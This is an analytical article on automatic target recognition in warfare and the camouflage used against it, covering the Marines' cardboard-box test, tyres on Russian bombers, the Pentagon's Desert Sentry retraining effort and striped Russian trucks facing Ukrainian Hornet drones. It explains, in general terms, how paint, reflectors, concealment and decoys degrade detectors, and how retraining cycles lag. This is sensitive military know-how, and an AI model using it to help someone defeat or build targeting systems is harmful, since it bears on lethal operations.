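# How AI targeting systems adapt to camouflage, and how camouflage adapts to them

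## How an image detector recognises a target, and how camouflage defeats it

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and identify military objects in images from cameras, radar or sonar. Armed forces want it because drones and satellites collect far more pictures than analysts can look through. The US Department of Defense developed such software for drone video under Project Maven, according to a U.S. Naval Institute essay on deceiving these systems. For most of the history of camouflage, designers had to fool human observers, but now they have to account for software too. When the software's owners notice that a disguise works, they can update the software, and the other side can then choose a new disguise.

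Piner and Motes (2021) wrote *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* in response to an inquirer who was building target-recognition software for the US military and also wanted ways to hide from an opponent's software.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells an often repeated story about such software in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. He heard it from Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The system was built to detect approaching people as part of Squad X, a DARPA programme to give infantry squads a better picture of their surroundings. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply data. On the seventh day, Root set them a game in which any Marine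 who touched the system's robot undetected would win.

The system detected none of the eight Marines who took part in the test. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The press accounts don't describe how the other three avoided detection.

The story rests on Root's recollection, and nobody seems to have published data from the test. In Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), a DARPA spokesperson said that the passage in Scharre's book appeared to refer to "an early prototype test" under Squad X, and that the next experiment had exceeded expectations in a much harder environment. The spokesperson gave no figures. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) confirms that Root managed the programme and that Marines took part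 in its exercises, but does not mention a box. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result was no guide to what AI could do in 2023. The test is therefore a good illustration of how a current system fails, but poor evidence of how often it does.

### What the software computes

A detector is software that finds objects of given classes in an image. It takes in a grid of pixel values and produces a list of boxes drawn around parts of the image, each with a class name ("person", "truck") and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A neural network turns the pixels into this list. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

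To train a detector's neural network, people collect images, draw boxes around the objects and label them. A training program then adjusts the parameters until the network's boxes and labels mostly agree with the human ones. Nobody writes a rule into the network that tanks have tracks. The labelled images are called the training data, and image-recognition models use millions of them, according to Scharre's 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*.

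The confidence score measures how closely a patch of the image matches the patterns the detector learned for a class. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the software reports only detections that score above it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a somersaulting Marine scored just under the threshold or close to zero, since the screen would have stayed empty either way. A lower threshold would have caught a Marine who scored just under it, but only new training data would have helped with one who scored close to zero.

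Images unlike the training data are out of distribution, so the detector's past accuracy no longer predicts how well it will perform on them. Scharre concluded that the detector missed people somersaulting because "the AI had been trained to detect humans walking". Root thought people were harder to recognise than vehicles because a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, whereas a person looks different walking, standing or carrying a weapon. Training on six days of one squad walking covered a small part of that range.

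Detectors can fail even when no one is trying to deceive them. The US Navy acknowledged in an SBIR request for proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, that recognisers developed for a uniform seabed with little marine life perform worse in coastal waters, where they fail to tell targets from clutter. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues found the same problem on land in a RAND Corporation study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They filmed an undisguised Jeep from a drone over foliage and high desert and ran three detectors on the video. None had a class for Jeeps, and two were not designed for desert. The detectors drew a box around the Jeep in most frames, but one of them often labelled it a building.

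### Four tactics and the errors they cause

Zhang and colleagues classify an opponent's tactics by the type of error they cause in the detector's output. Stealth causes false negatives (missed targets), and decoys cause false positives (false alarms). Dividing the tactics further, into four groups, helps because different tactics need different remedies.

Concealment hides most or all of the target from the camera. A truck under a thick net or inside a shed contributes few pixels to the image or none, and a person studying the same image will miss it too. Retraining the detector is little help here. If DARPA's engineers had labelled pictures of the cardboard box as "person", the new detector would have reported every box in the street. A human guard would have stopped that box because it was moving and giggling came from inside, but a single photograph doesn't record movement or sound.

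A detector also misses targets that look unfamiliar, even when a person can see them easily. The somersaulting Marines were in plain view, and so is a vehicle with odd paint or an adversarial pattern, which is a surface pattern computed to make a detector fail. Retraining is most likely to work against this tactic because the image still contains the information that gives the target away.

A target can imitate a harmless object so that the detector assigns it the wrong class. The Marine with the fir tree tried this, but a detector whose only class is "person" cannot label anything a tree, so the result looks the same as any other miss. If the detector has more classes, its record can show the wrong label. The essay from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a hypothetical detector whose training images happened to show grey warships and container ships in black, blue or green. The network might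 come to rely on hull colour, and a navy could then get a destroyer labelled a container ship by repainting it. (First World War dazzle paint had a different purpose, which was to make a ship's heading hard to judge.) The repainting idea is an untested conjecture about what a network might learn, and the essay also suggests altering the ship's outline.

Decoys are false targets meant to be detected and attacked, like the inflatable tanks the Allies used to mislead German intelligence before the Normandy landings. A detector that reports a convincing inflatable tank as a tank is working as trained, but the report is still a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues argue that such false alarms waste staff time, and that the defender may eventually have to ignore the AI system. They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies,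 but this conclusion does not cover decoys, which they left out of their experiments.

### Recall, precision and the price of a lower threshold

Recall and precision measure how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of real targets it finds, and precision is the share of its reported targets that are real.

A hypothetical example shows how raising recall can lower precision. A drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The detector finds 90 of the military vehicles (90% recall) and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 9,900 (a 0.1% false-alarm rate), so its precision is 90%. The other side then repaints its vehicles, and recall drops to 50%. The operators lower the confidence threshold, which brings recall back up to 80% but also flags more civilian vehicles, raising the false-alarm rate to 1%. The detector now flags 80 military vehicles and about 99 civilian ones, so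 precision falls to about 45%.

| Invented case | Hits | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old paint, original threshold | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| New paint, original threshold | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 83% |
| New paint, lower threshold | 80 | 20 | 99 | 80% | 45% |

In the last row, the detector again finds most of the military vehicles, but more than half of the vehicles it reports are civilian. Paint meant to hide trucks now causes false alarms, because the operators accepted more of them in order to miss fewer military vehicles. Decoys cause false alarms directly. Adding 50 convincing ones to the first row leaves recall at 90% but lowers precision to 60%.

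Precision also depends on how rare the targets are. If only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the same detector at its original threshold would get 9 hits and still about 10 false alarms, a precision of about 47%. Precision measured on a test set with many tanks therefore does not apply to a road where almost all the vehicles are civilian.

Average precision (AP) summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. The tester moves the threshold from high to low, records the precision at each level of recall and averages the results. A perfect detector, which finds every target and scores each one above every false alarm, gets 100%. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a detection counted as correct only if the box was accurate and the vehicle type was right, so misclassifying a vehicle lowered the score just as missing it did.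 AP is convenient for comparing detectors, but operators work at one threshold and can't work out from AP how many false alarms they will get there.

### What "the AI learns" means in practice

When an army or a company claims that its AI has learned to recognise a new disguise, this usually means that people have retrained it. They collect and label images of the disguised object, add them to the training data, and run the training program again. They then test the AI on both old and new images, because training on new images can worsen its performance on old ones. Finally, they distribute the updated software to the drones or command posts that use it.

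Each step needs people and data. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, a Navy speaker named Haase wanted systems that recognise a target from a single example or none, but said "that is not the world we live in at the moment". The article is undated and the field moves fast, so that assessment may be out of date. He also said developers can only use data that someone has stored, labelled and made accessible, which is less likely to change.

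Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to locate and identify ten types of military vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, which are built up from radar echoes along a sensor's path. It reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 57%. They then added to the centre of each vehicle the simulated reflection of a corner reflector, a foot-wide metal shape that reflects radar back and shows up as a bright spot. The mAP fell to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random through the scene had no effect, so the drop came from the bright spot's effect on the vehicle's own image. After the researchers retrained the detector to cope with centred reflectors, its mAP was 56%.

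That recovery was nearly complete, but it was achieved on a computer against one known trick in one known position. No opponent responded by moving the reflector or using a larger one. The researchers expected that a large enough reflector could hide the whole scene. The target would then be concealed rather than just unfamiliar, leaving the detector little to learn from.

Outside a laboratory, the retraining cycle runs from the first use of a new disguise to the fielding of a detector that recognises it. Zhang and colleagues estimate days to weeks to develop a fix, hours to send out a software update and weeks to train personnel. They give no number for the first step, noticing that something is wrong. Its length is "highly variable" and depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. This step may well be the longest, since a missed target leaves no log entry to alert anyone.

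Project AMMO, a US Navy programme for underwater drones that hunt mines, is a working example of the rest of the cycle. Its software lets the Navy monitor how its detectors perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026). Updating a detector for a new type of mine used to take up to six months. Domino Data Lab, the contractor, says it has cut that to days. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that worked with the programme's vendors, claims the same improvement in a blog post that Verdict reported. Both have an interest in the figure, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. Domino's chief operating officer gave a different comparison, being ready for Iranian mines "in a week rather than a year", when describing a hypothetical move of drones from the Baltic to the Strait of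 Hormuz.

In Project AMMO, people change the software between missions. A weapon that adapted during a mission would have to alter its software's parameters using images that no person had labelled, and nobody could test the altered version before the weapon selected a target.

Some weapons that look adaptive don't recognise anything. On a range in Ukraine in 2024, Scharre watched a pilot choose a target and take his hands off the controls. The drone then flew into the target by itself. Its guidance had locked onto some pixels and kept the drone centred on them, without sophisticated machine learning. Such a tracker has no "truck" class and no confidence score that a camouflage pattern could lower. Camouflage can still mislead the pilot before the lock, or leave too little contrast for the tracker to follow the target.

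### Responses that leave the detector as it is

Because retraining is slow, armies look for protection that doesn't depend on it. One option is to add a second kind of sensor. A printed pattern that defeats a camera doesn't affect radar, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a microphone would have picked up the Marines' giggling. But sensors can fail together. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have been wrong.

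The same accident shows the value of tracking over time. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its classification of the woman at least six times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions even when the class changes, and the US accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. For target recognition, this means that an object moving steadily along a road deserves attention whatever its label in any one frame.

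Zhang and colleagues calculate that a vehicle whose pattern fools the detector 99% of the time would still be detected once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for a clever program to plot its track. That figure implies about 30 frames a second, with the vehicle detected in one frame in a hundred, and it treats each frame as independent. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a detector that misses a truck in one will tend to miss it in the next, and the real gaps between detections could be a good deal longer.

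The safeguard that military buyers most often require is a human check. Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026) describes a US request for weapon stations that tell drones from birds faster than an operator can. The request also requires a human in the loop, and bidders who leave one out may be disqualified. These two requirements are in tension, because a person who has to keep pace with the software has little time to disagree with it. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* makes the same objection to the Bullfrog, a robotic machine gun whose operator must approve each engagement. The operator may have to decide under pressure and rely largely on what the software displays. The manufacturer replied that the gun has robust protections against engaging people without human oversight.

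Even an unhurried reviewer can correct only the detector's false alerts. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues studied, people check only what the software has flagged, because there is too much footage to check the rest. In the last row of the invented example, the reviewer would get 179 alerts and could throw out the 99 false ones, but the alerts would not include the 20 military vehicles that the detector missed.

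## Tyres on Russian bombers and the American plan to retrain detectors in a week

On 28 August 2023 a commercial satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber with car tyres laid across its wings and the middle of its fuselage. It was at Engels-2, a Russian air base that Ukraine had repeatedly attacked with long-range drones, some 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. By 8 September a picture also showed tyres on a Su-34, a much smaller strike aircraft.

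Nobody outside Russia knew what the tyres were for. Some observers thought they were physical protection, and The Defense Post reproduces a post from 3 September 2023 saying the Russians expected them to protect bombers from drones. Others thought they broke up the aircraft's infrared signature, the pattern of warm and cool areas that a heat-sensitive camera records. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) says the site had argued from the start that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare their camera's view with stored pictures. Ukraine had recently begun to receive Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, which use an infrared camera in the last stage of flight. It was also firing a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile, reportedly with a similar seeker.

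These explanations are compatible. A seeker that matches infrared images will perform worse if the target's infrared image changes, and a layer of rubber might also stop some fragments.

A year later, Schuyler Moore discussed the tyres at a think-tank event in Washington on 13 September 2024. She was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. According to the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of a trick that works on image-recognition software. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

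The War Zone reported this under a headline saying the US military had confirmed the site's theory, but Moore did not go that far. She described an effect on software but did not name the models, give a figure or say what Russian commanders intended. Her colleague Michael Foster, Central Command's chief data officer, had been more careful that June in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters*. He said the Russians were "presumably" trying to defeat something that was targeting the bombers, and called the defeat of AI the "presumed point". The press accounts quote no Russian official. It is reasonable to infer that the tyres were aimed at software, but Moore's remarks did not confirm it.

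### What tyres could do to a missile and to a detector

The missiles and the models that Moore had in mind probably work differently, and tyres could upset both.

An image-matching seeker carries a library of pictures loaded before launch. In the simplest version, a program compares the live picture with a stored one at many positions and scores the similarity at each. The seeker aims at the best match if its score is high enough. A bare wing is a long, even shape with a sharp edge. Tyres add dark rings to the surface and break up the edge, and in infrared they also change the contrast, because rubber warms and cools at a different rate from metal. This lowers the similarity score, so the seeker may find no match, or a better one somewhere else. Russian crews had also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and according to The War Zone, these were most likely meant to draw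 imaging seekers away from the real aircraft.

A trained detector relies on patterns learned from its training data rather than on a stored picture. If nearly all the aircraft in that data had bare wings, a bomber under tyres is out of distribution and may score below the threshold. But the tail, engines, nose, shadow and parking stand look much as they did before. A detector that relies mostly on those cues might lose very little accuracy, while one that relies on clean swept wings could fail badly. Measuring the effect would be easy, since satellites photographed the same bases before and after the tyres arrived, but neither Moore nor Foster cited such a test.

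The remedies also differ. The seeker's library needs a usable picture of a tyre-covered bomber, while the detector needs retraining on a set of such pictures. Both remedies are likely to work because tyres hide so little. People looking at the satellite photograph immediately recognised a Tu-95.

### The museum aircraft and the strikes of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 small Ukrainian drones, launched from trucks parked near the bases, struck bombers and other aircraft at four Russian airfields. Within hours a story spread that Ukraine had trained image-recognition AI on old Soviet bombers in a museum, and that the AI had then picked out the same types on Russian runways. The story seemed to show that AI could recognise the bombers despite the tyres.

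The story goes back to Clash Report, a Turkish social-media account. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* quotes its post, which said that Ukrainian military intelligence had scanned Russian bombers the year before and "trained AI to recognize them". Litnarovych, in *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases*, repeated the account's claim and said the aircraft were in a museum collection of heavy bombers at Poltava. Kyiv Post (2025) added detail the next day in an article reprinted as GIPI's *Ukraine Trained AI for Its ‘Spiders Web’ Airfield Drone Attacks*. Citing the Ukrainian news site Antikor, it said that military intelligence officers had taken hundreds of photographs of the Poltava aircraft from every angle. It also said that Clash Report had written about the training the previous July, which, if true, means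 the story was not invented after the strikes to explain them.

More cautious publications then repeated the claim. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) introduced it with "reports suggest". In CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar wrote that the museum aircraft "likely served as training data" for software that helped the pilots aim. She also noted that autonomous strikes guided by AI had not been publicly confirmed.

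The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), which ran the operation, made a narrower claim. (Military intelligence, which supposedly took the photographs, is a separate agency.) The SBU's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* says that the drones combined "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention". According to the statement, some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route "using AI", and the warhead went off automatically on contact with the target. The statement does not mention a museum or software that recognises aircraft.

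Michael Winberg, in *We have the technology!* in the journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, thinks recognition software is unnecessary to explain any of this. He finds "very little, if any, evidence" in the footage for AI trained on museum photographs. The videos show the screen of ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists, which can fly a drone along a list of coordinates and carry out a command at the last one. If planners knew from intelligence that a bomber usually stood at a certain spot, they could send the drone there to land and explode. It would hit whatever stood at the coordinates, whether or not it was covered in tyres.

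Most of the drones seem to have had human pilots. SBU head Vasyl Maliuk said that his best drone operators gathered at a control point to carry out the plan, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence-intelligence company Janes, concludes that operators probably took manual control near the targets. Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025) reports that the operators had trained from the outset to hit fuel tanks and missile pylons. Kyiv Post had taken the drones' accuracy in hitting those points, instead of just crashing into the aircraft, as a sign of AI. A visit to Poltava to learn where a Tu-95's fuel tanks are would have been as useful for training people as for training AI.

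The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) found tyres on the wings of aircraft at Olenya, in the far north, where the drones targeted the wings of Tu-95s. Footage from another base shows drones landing on two A-50 radar planes, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags. Janes assessed that the operation destroyed 12 aircraft (seven of them Tu-95s), damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. The SBU claimed to have hit 41.

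So tyres did not save aircraft from people who could see them through a camera. The strikes don't show whether software had learned to recognise aircraft covered with tyres. The museum story doesn't show this either, even if it is entirely true, because no version mentions tyres on the Poltava aircraft. The bombers at Olenya would have been unfamiliar to a detector trained only on photographs of bare ones, which is the problem Moore described. Showing that the software coped would take a record of its detections on covered and uncovered aircraft, made without a pilot choosing the target, and no such record has been made public.

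In the same month, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) described drones that can perform tasks they were trained for but cannot adapt to battlefield conditions without human fine-tuning. Central Command was trying to speed up that fine-tuning.

### Desert Sentry

Moore used the tyres to argue that a detector updated "say, twice a year" is of little use when the enemy has started covering things in tarpaulins or driving different vehicles. If it takes six months to retrain the software to recognise bombers with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and the model will fail again. Gregory Allen, who chaired the event, said engineers who build self-driving cars have no such opponent, since stop signs will still be red next week. He cited Bondar's view that models in Ukraine need to change weekly because Russian tactics do.

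The tyres are an odd example of such speed. Russian crews were laying them in August 2023, and they were still on aircraft in June 2025, about 21 months later. Even a detector updated twice a year would have had three chances to catch up in that time. Moore's "next day" was hypothetical, and the striped trucks of 2026 are a better case for judging how fast disguises change. The tyres do show the difference in effort between disguising an aircraft and retraining a detector. A ground crew can perhaps cover a bomber in an afternoon, and Moore told DefenseScoop that anyone training a model has to keep up with the time it takes to throw tyres on.

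Central Command responded with Desert Sentry, a search for commercial software that would let its own analysts build detectors. It ran the search with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. Defense Daily's *CENTCOM, CDAO Want Easier Way To Use Computer Vision* dates the solicitation to 31 May 2024, and companies had until the end of June to submit three-page proposals. The goal was to let military staff create well-performing models "in 7 days or less", according to CDAO's *CENTCOM Desert Sentry*.

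Foster said that analysts usually tell developers what they need, then "stand by and wait for something to come back". With Desert Sentry, the analyst who first noticed the tyres would do the developers' work. The software takes in images or video and cuts large images into smaller pieces. The analyst defines the classes and labels the objects, and a second person can review the labels. The software then makes altered copies of the labelled images to enlarge the set, trains a network and scores it on images held back from training. It produces a package that runs on a computer with no outside connection.

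Altered copies help in a case like this, where there may be only a few dozen pictures of the new disguise. Rotating or brightening a photograph gives the network more examples to learn from, but the arrangement of tyres stays the same. A detector trained this way could therefore learn the pattern on three particular bombers and still miss a fourth. Testing on held-back images will reveal the problem only if those images show aircraft that weren't in the training set.

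Foster called the idea a "gap filler" for urgent needs, alongside the slower programmes that aim for the best possible accuracy. The CDAO's announcement lists the usual measures (precision, recall and F1, which combines the two) but sets no minimum score.

Moore said in September 2024 that about 100 companies had applied and five remained. The following month, each company was to give its software to one of five groups of users and then have no contact with them. This was mainly to test whether an analyst far from any engineer could manage alone, and how well the models detected things was secondary. Moore's hypothesis was that users could take over much of the work of shaping models, though she said this might be wrong and that the only way to know was to try.

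No results from that test seem to have appeared. The next public news came on 22 January 2026, when Raft (2026), a defence software company, announced that it had won a contract for Desert Sentry after a five-day contest that Central Command hosted "last fall". Read literally, that means autumn 2025, a year after the test Moore had announced, and Raft doesn't explain how the contest and the test were related. ExecutiveBiz's *Raft Wins CDAO OTA for Operator-Controlled AI Mission System* repeats the news from Raft's statement. Raft announced the contract almost 20 months after the solicitation.

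Raft says that its system allows "model refresh in days" and that operators used it to create models for situations nobody had planned for. If they did that during the five-day contest, they beat the seven-day goal. But the release doesn't give precision or recall figures, the number of images used or a comparison with the detectors already in service, and Raft had good reason to describe its product favourably while celebrating a contract. The announcement does show that the project survived and that the Pentagon was willing to pay for the next stage.

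### Secret images and frozen models

Easier software removes one cause of delay, but Shelby Pierson argues in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that the barriers to using computer vision are now mainly institutional. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government.

The first problem she describes is secrecy. The most relevant images of an enemy's new camouflage are often classified and stored on separate networks at different levels of classification, and moving them between networks is slow. The developers who could retrain the model often don't have permission to see the images. Desert Sentry might ease this problem, because the analysts who label the images already have access to them and the finished package can run on an isolated network.

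It would do less about approval. Pierson writes that the Pentagon buys AI as if it were ordinary finished software, and that its approval processes "freeze models in time". Approval applies to a particular version, and a retrained detector is a different version, so an analyst could have a model retrained to recognise bombers covered in tyres and still have no authority to use it.

How much approval a model should need depends on what it is for. An intelligence analyst searching a large area may only need to know that an object is a tank. For targeting, Pierson says, the difference between a T-72 and a T-90 can matter legally and politically, and the label has to stay correct across sensors, weather and time. Those finer labels are harder to obtain and go out of date faster as the enemy modifies equipment. A quick model from Desert Sentry therefore seems better suited to helping an analyst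 decide where to look than to choosing what to strike, which fits Foster's description of it as a gap filler. Pierson, who spent her career in the field, argues for faster adoption, but her paper gives no measured delays, so it can't show which of these obstacles causes the longest delay.

Pierson's main example of a programme that overcame such obstacles is Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find objects in drone video, which Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work launched in 2017. She says it succeeded because it took on one narrow task, and because engineers and operators kept revising the models together on live mission data. The recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s, she writes, had been brittle and sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain.

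Maven had some of that weakness too, and its early detectors had a reputation for losing accuracy in unfamiliar conditions such as snow. Snow changes a tank's appearance in roughly the way that tyres are meant to change a bomber's. Pierson gives no accuracy figures, and a score from an early version would be a poor guide to the current one after years of new data. The Army has since built the Maven Smart System on the same approach, and Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *US Department of War uses AI vision in Operation Epic Fury* describes Maven as in use in the Middle East conflict. Raft says that its Desert Sentry software connects to Maven's workflows, so the older programme supplies the general detectors and the new one patches them.

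### Why a seven-day model is not a seven-day cycle

Zhang and colleagues, in the RAND study discussed earlier, compare all this with electronic warfare in the Second World War. Allied and Axis engineers kept inventing radio and radar devices and then ways to defeat them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the contest was decided by how quickly each side recognised that the enemy had defeated a device, took it out of use and issued a new one. They consider the repair the easy part for AI, and write that once someone has detected an attack, updating a model against that specific example is "often trivial".

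The discussion of Desert Sentry doesn't cover taking the defeated detector out of use. While the analysts are labelling tyres, the old detector is still running and reporting an airfield as empty, so someone has to tell its users to stop relying on it for bombers. The comparison with radar also makes AI look better than it should in one respect. A radar operator under heavy jamming could usually tell from the screen that something was wrong, but a detector that misses a bomber gives its user no sign of the error.

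In a hypothetical case, an enemy repaints all its vehicles every 14 days, each time in a pattern new to the detector. The defender needs four days to notice the change, seven to collect and label images and build a new model, three to test and approve it, and three to distribute it, for a total of 17 days. Testing matters more if the model will guide a weapon.

The detector for the first pattern arrives on day 17, but the enemy switched to the second pattern on day 14. The detector for the second pattern arrives on day 31, three days after the third pattern appeared. Every detector is three days late, even though each model takes only seven days to retrain. A second team working in parallel doesn't help, because it still takes 17 days from a pattern's first appearance to field its detector.

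If the defender shortens the whole cycle to seven days, the detector arrives halfway through each pattern's 14-day life and is current half the time. In general, if the cycle takes *T* days and the enemy repaints every *R* days, the detector is current for 1 − *T*/*R* of the time when *T* is less than *R*, and never otherwise.

Moore's scenario is harsher because her enemy changes the disguise the day after the new detector starts working, rather than on a fixed schedule. If he needs *D* days to respond, the detector is current for *D* days out of every *T* + *D*.

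| Whole retraining cycle (invented) | Share of time current if the enemy repaints every 14 days | Share of time current if the enemy repaints one day after each new detector arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0% | 0.6% |
| 17 days | 0% | 6% |
| 7 days | 50% | 13% |
| 3 days | 79% | 25% |

If an enemy can change its camouflage overnight, even a three-day retraining cycle leaves the detector out of date three-quarters of the time. To keep that pace, the enemy would have to learn within a day that the detector had changed and have a new disguise ready for every vehicle, and armies can rarely do either. The enemy also has trouble noticing changes, because it can't tell from a destroyed truck whether software or a person found it, so it may keep using a pattern for weeks after it has stopped working.

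The example also overstates the defender's difficulty by assuming that every pattern is new. Real crews run out of ideas and reuse old patterns, and a detector that has kept its earlier training images will recognise them on the first day. Training on many disguises may also teach it to rely on features that paint doesn't change. On the other hand, four days is an optimistic guess for how long the defender takes to notice a new pattern, the one delay that Zhang and colleagues would not estimate. If the defender took 20 days to realise that trucks were missing from the reports, even a model built in an hour would arrive too late for a pattern used for 14 days.

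## Striped trucks and Ukrainian strike drones, 2026

Russian trucks with black and white stripes began to appear in photographs at the end of May 2026, about two months after Ukrainian drones started hunting supply vehicles far behind the front. This case is easier to date than that of the tyres on the bombers. The trucks faced an identified model of drone with onboard recognition software, and a Ukrainian government body commented on the stripes within little more than a week of their appearance. Nobody has published measurements of the paint's effect.

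### The road campaign and the first painted trucks

For more than a year Ukraine had sent drones against air defences, command posts and ammunition dumps between 25 and 200 kilometres behind the front. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026) dates Ukraine's explicit focus on supply trucks to early April. Many of the strikes were on the R-280, the highway from Rostov-on-Don through occupied southern Ukraine to Crimea. RUSI's *Ukraine’s Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia’s Rear Defences* reports that heavy trucks can't use the Kerch Bridge, the other way onto the peninsula, so freight moves overland in long convoys.

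Tochnyi, a group that locates strikes using open sources, counted 55 strikes on logistics vehicles in April and 130 in May. On 21 May the Russian-appointed governor of occupied Kherson region restricted non-essential traffic on the road. Six days later Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced another 5 billion hryvnias (about $113 million) for the most effective units, under the name "Logistical Lockdown".

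The earliest dated report of a striped truck seems to be one that Defense Express, a Ukrainian military news site, published on 30 May, cited in Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. Pro-Russian bloggers were posting similar pictures at the same time. One captioned his photograph "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), and another said the stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone. The purpose of the stripes is therefore better documented than that of the tyres, although the bloggers don't speak for the Russian army.

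*Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs that had appeared by 1 June, one with broadly straight stripes and the other with leaflike swirls. Both extended over the wheels and tyres. The painters had put white over the standard dark green, perhaps with some black.

About a week later, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might show the patterns already evolving, but the dates make that unlikely. Newdick's article, which shows both designs, appeared only two days after the first report of stripes, too soon for anyone to have retrained a detector, fielded it and provoked a new pattern. His captions also identify the striped truck as a KamAZ and the swirled one as a Ural, a different make. Two workshops painting to their own taste would explain the pictures just as well.

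It is also unclear how many trucks have the paint. One account on X wrote on 2 June that Russian forces had begun "mass-applying" it, while Newdick had seen "several images".

### What the software does on a Hornet

The Hornet is a small fixed-wing polystyrene drone that dives into its target and detonates a 5-kilogram warhead. Perennial Autonomy, the company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes it. The Kyiv Independent gives its price as $5,000 and RFE/RL as $6,000.

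For *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, Altman (2026) interviewed an anonymous drone officer of the First Corps Azov, the Ukrainian unit that adapted the Hornet for these attacks. The officer said the basic version flies up to 50 kilometres. His unit changed the engine and added Starlink satellite terminals, and its drones now reach 250 kilometres. The unit tested the changes in early winter and first used them in combat in January or February.

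Commanders give each unit a section of road, and intelligence officers tell it which vehicles and cargoes matter most. The Hornet usually flies along the road at about 200 metres, according to a Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). Software on the drone can pick out vehicles in the camera image. The operator chooses an object, whether or not the software has flagged it, and the drone dives at it without further steering. RFE/RL reports that this is called a "choose-and-forget attack sequence". Because the dive needs no pilot, one person can manage several drones at once.

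Stripes could interfere with the search, when the software has to score a patch of the picture as a truck, but they are much less likely to interfere with the dive. The press accounts don't explain how the Hornet follows its chosen target, but if it tracks a patch of pixels, like the drone that Scharre watched in 2024, bold stripes give it more contrast to track.

How well the paint can work therefore depends on how often the software works alone, and the Ukrainian accounts differ slightly on that. A spokesperson for Brave1, the government initiative behind many of Ukraine's battlefield inventions, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". The Azov officer said that his unit's policy is to leave the decision to the operator, but that the software could run the whole process, from recognising a type of target to attacking it, without one "if necessary". Khomenko's *Ukraine’s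 “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* makes a stronger claim in its title. It is based on footage of strikes on trucks that appeared on social media on 13 April, but a video of a drone diving at a truck can't show who or what selected the target.

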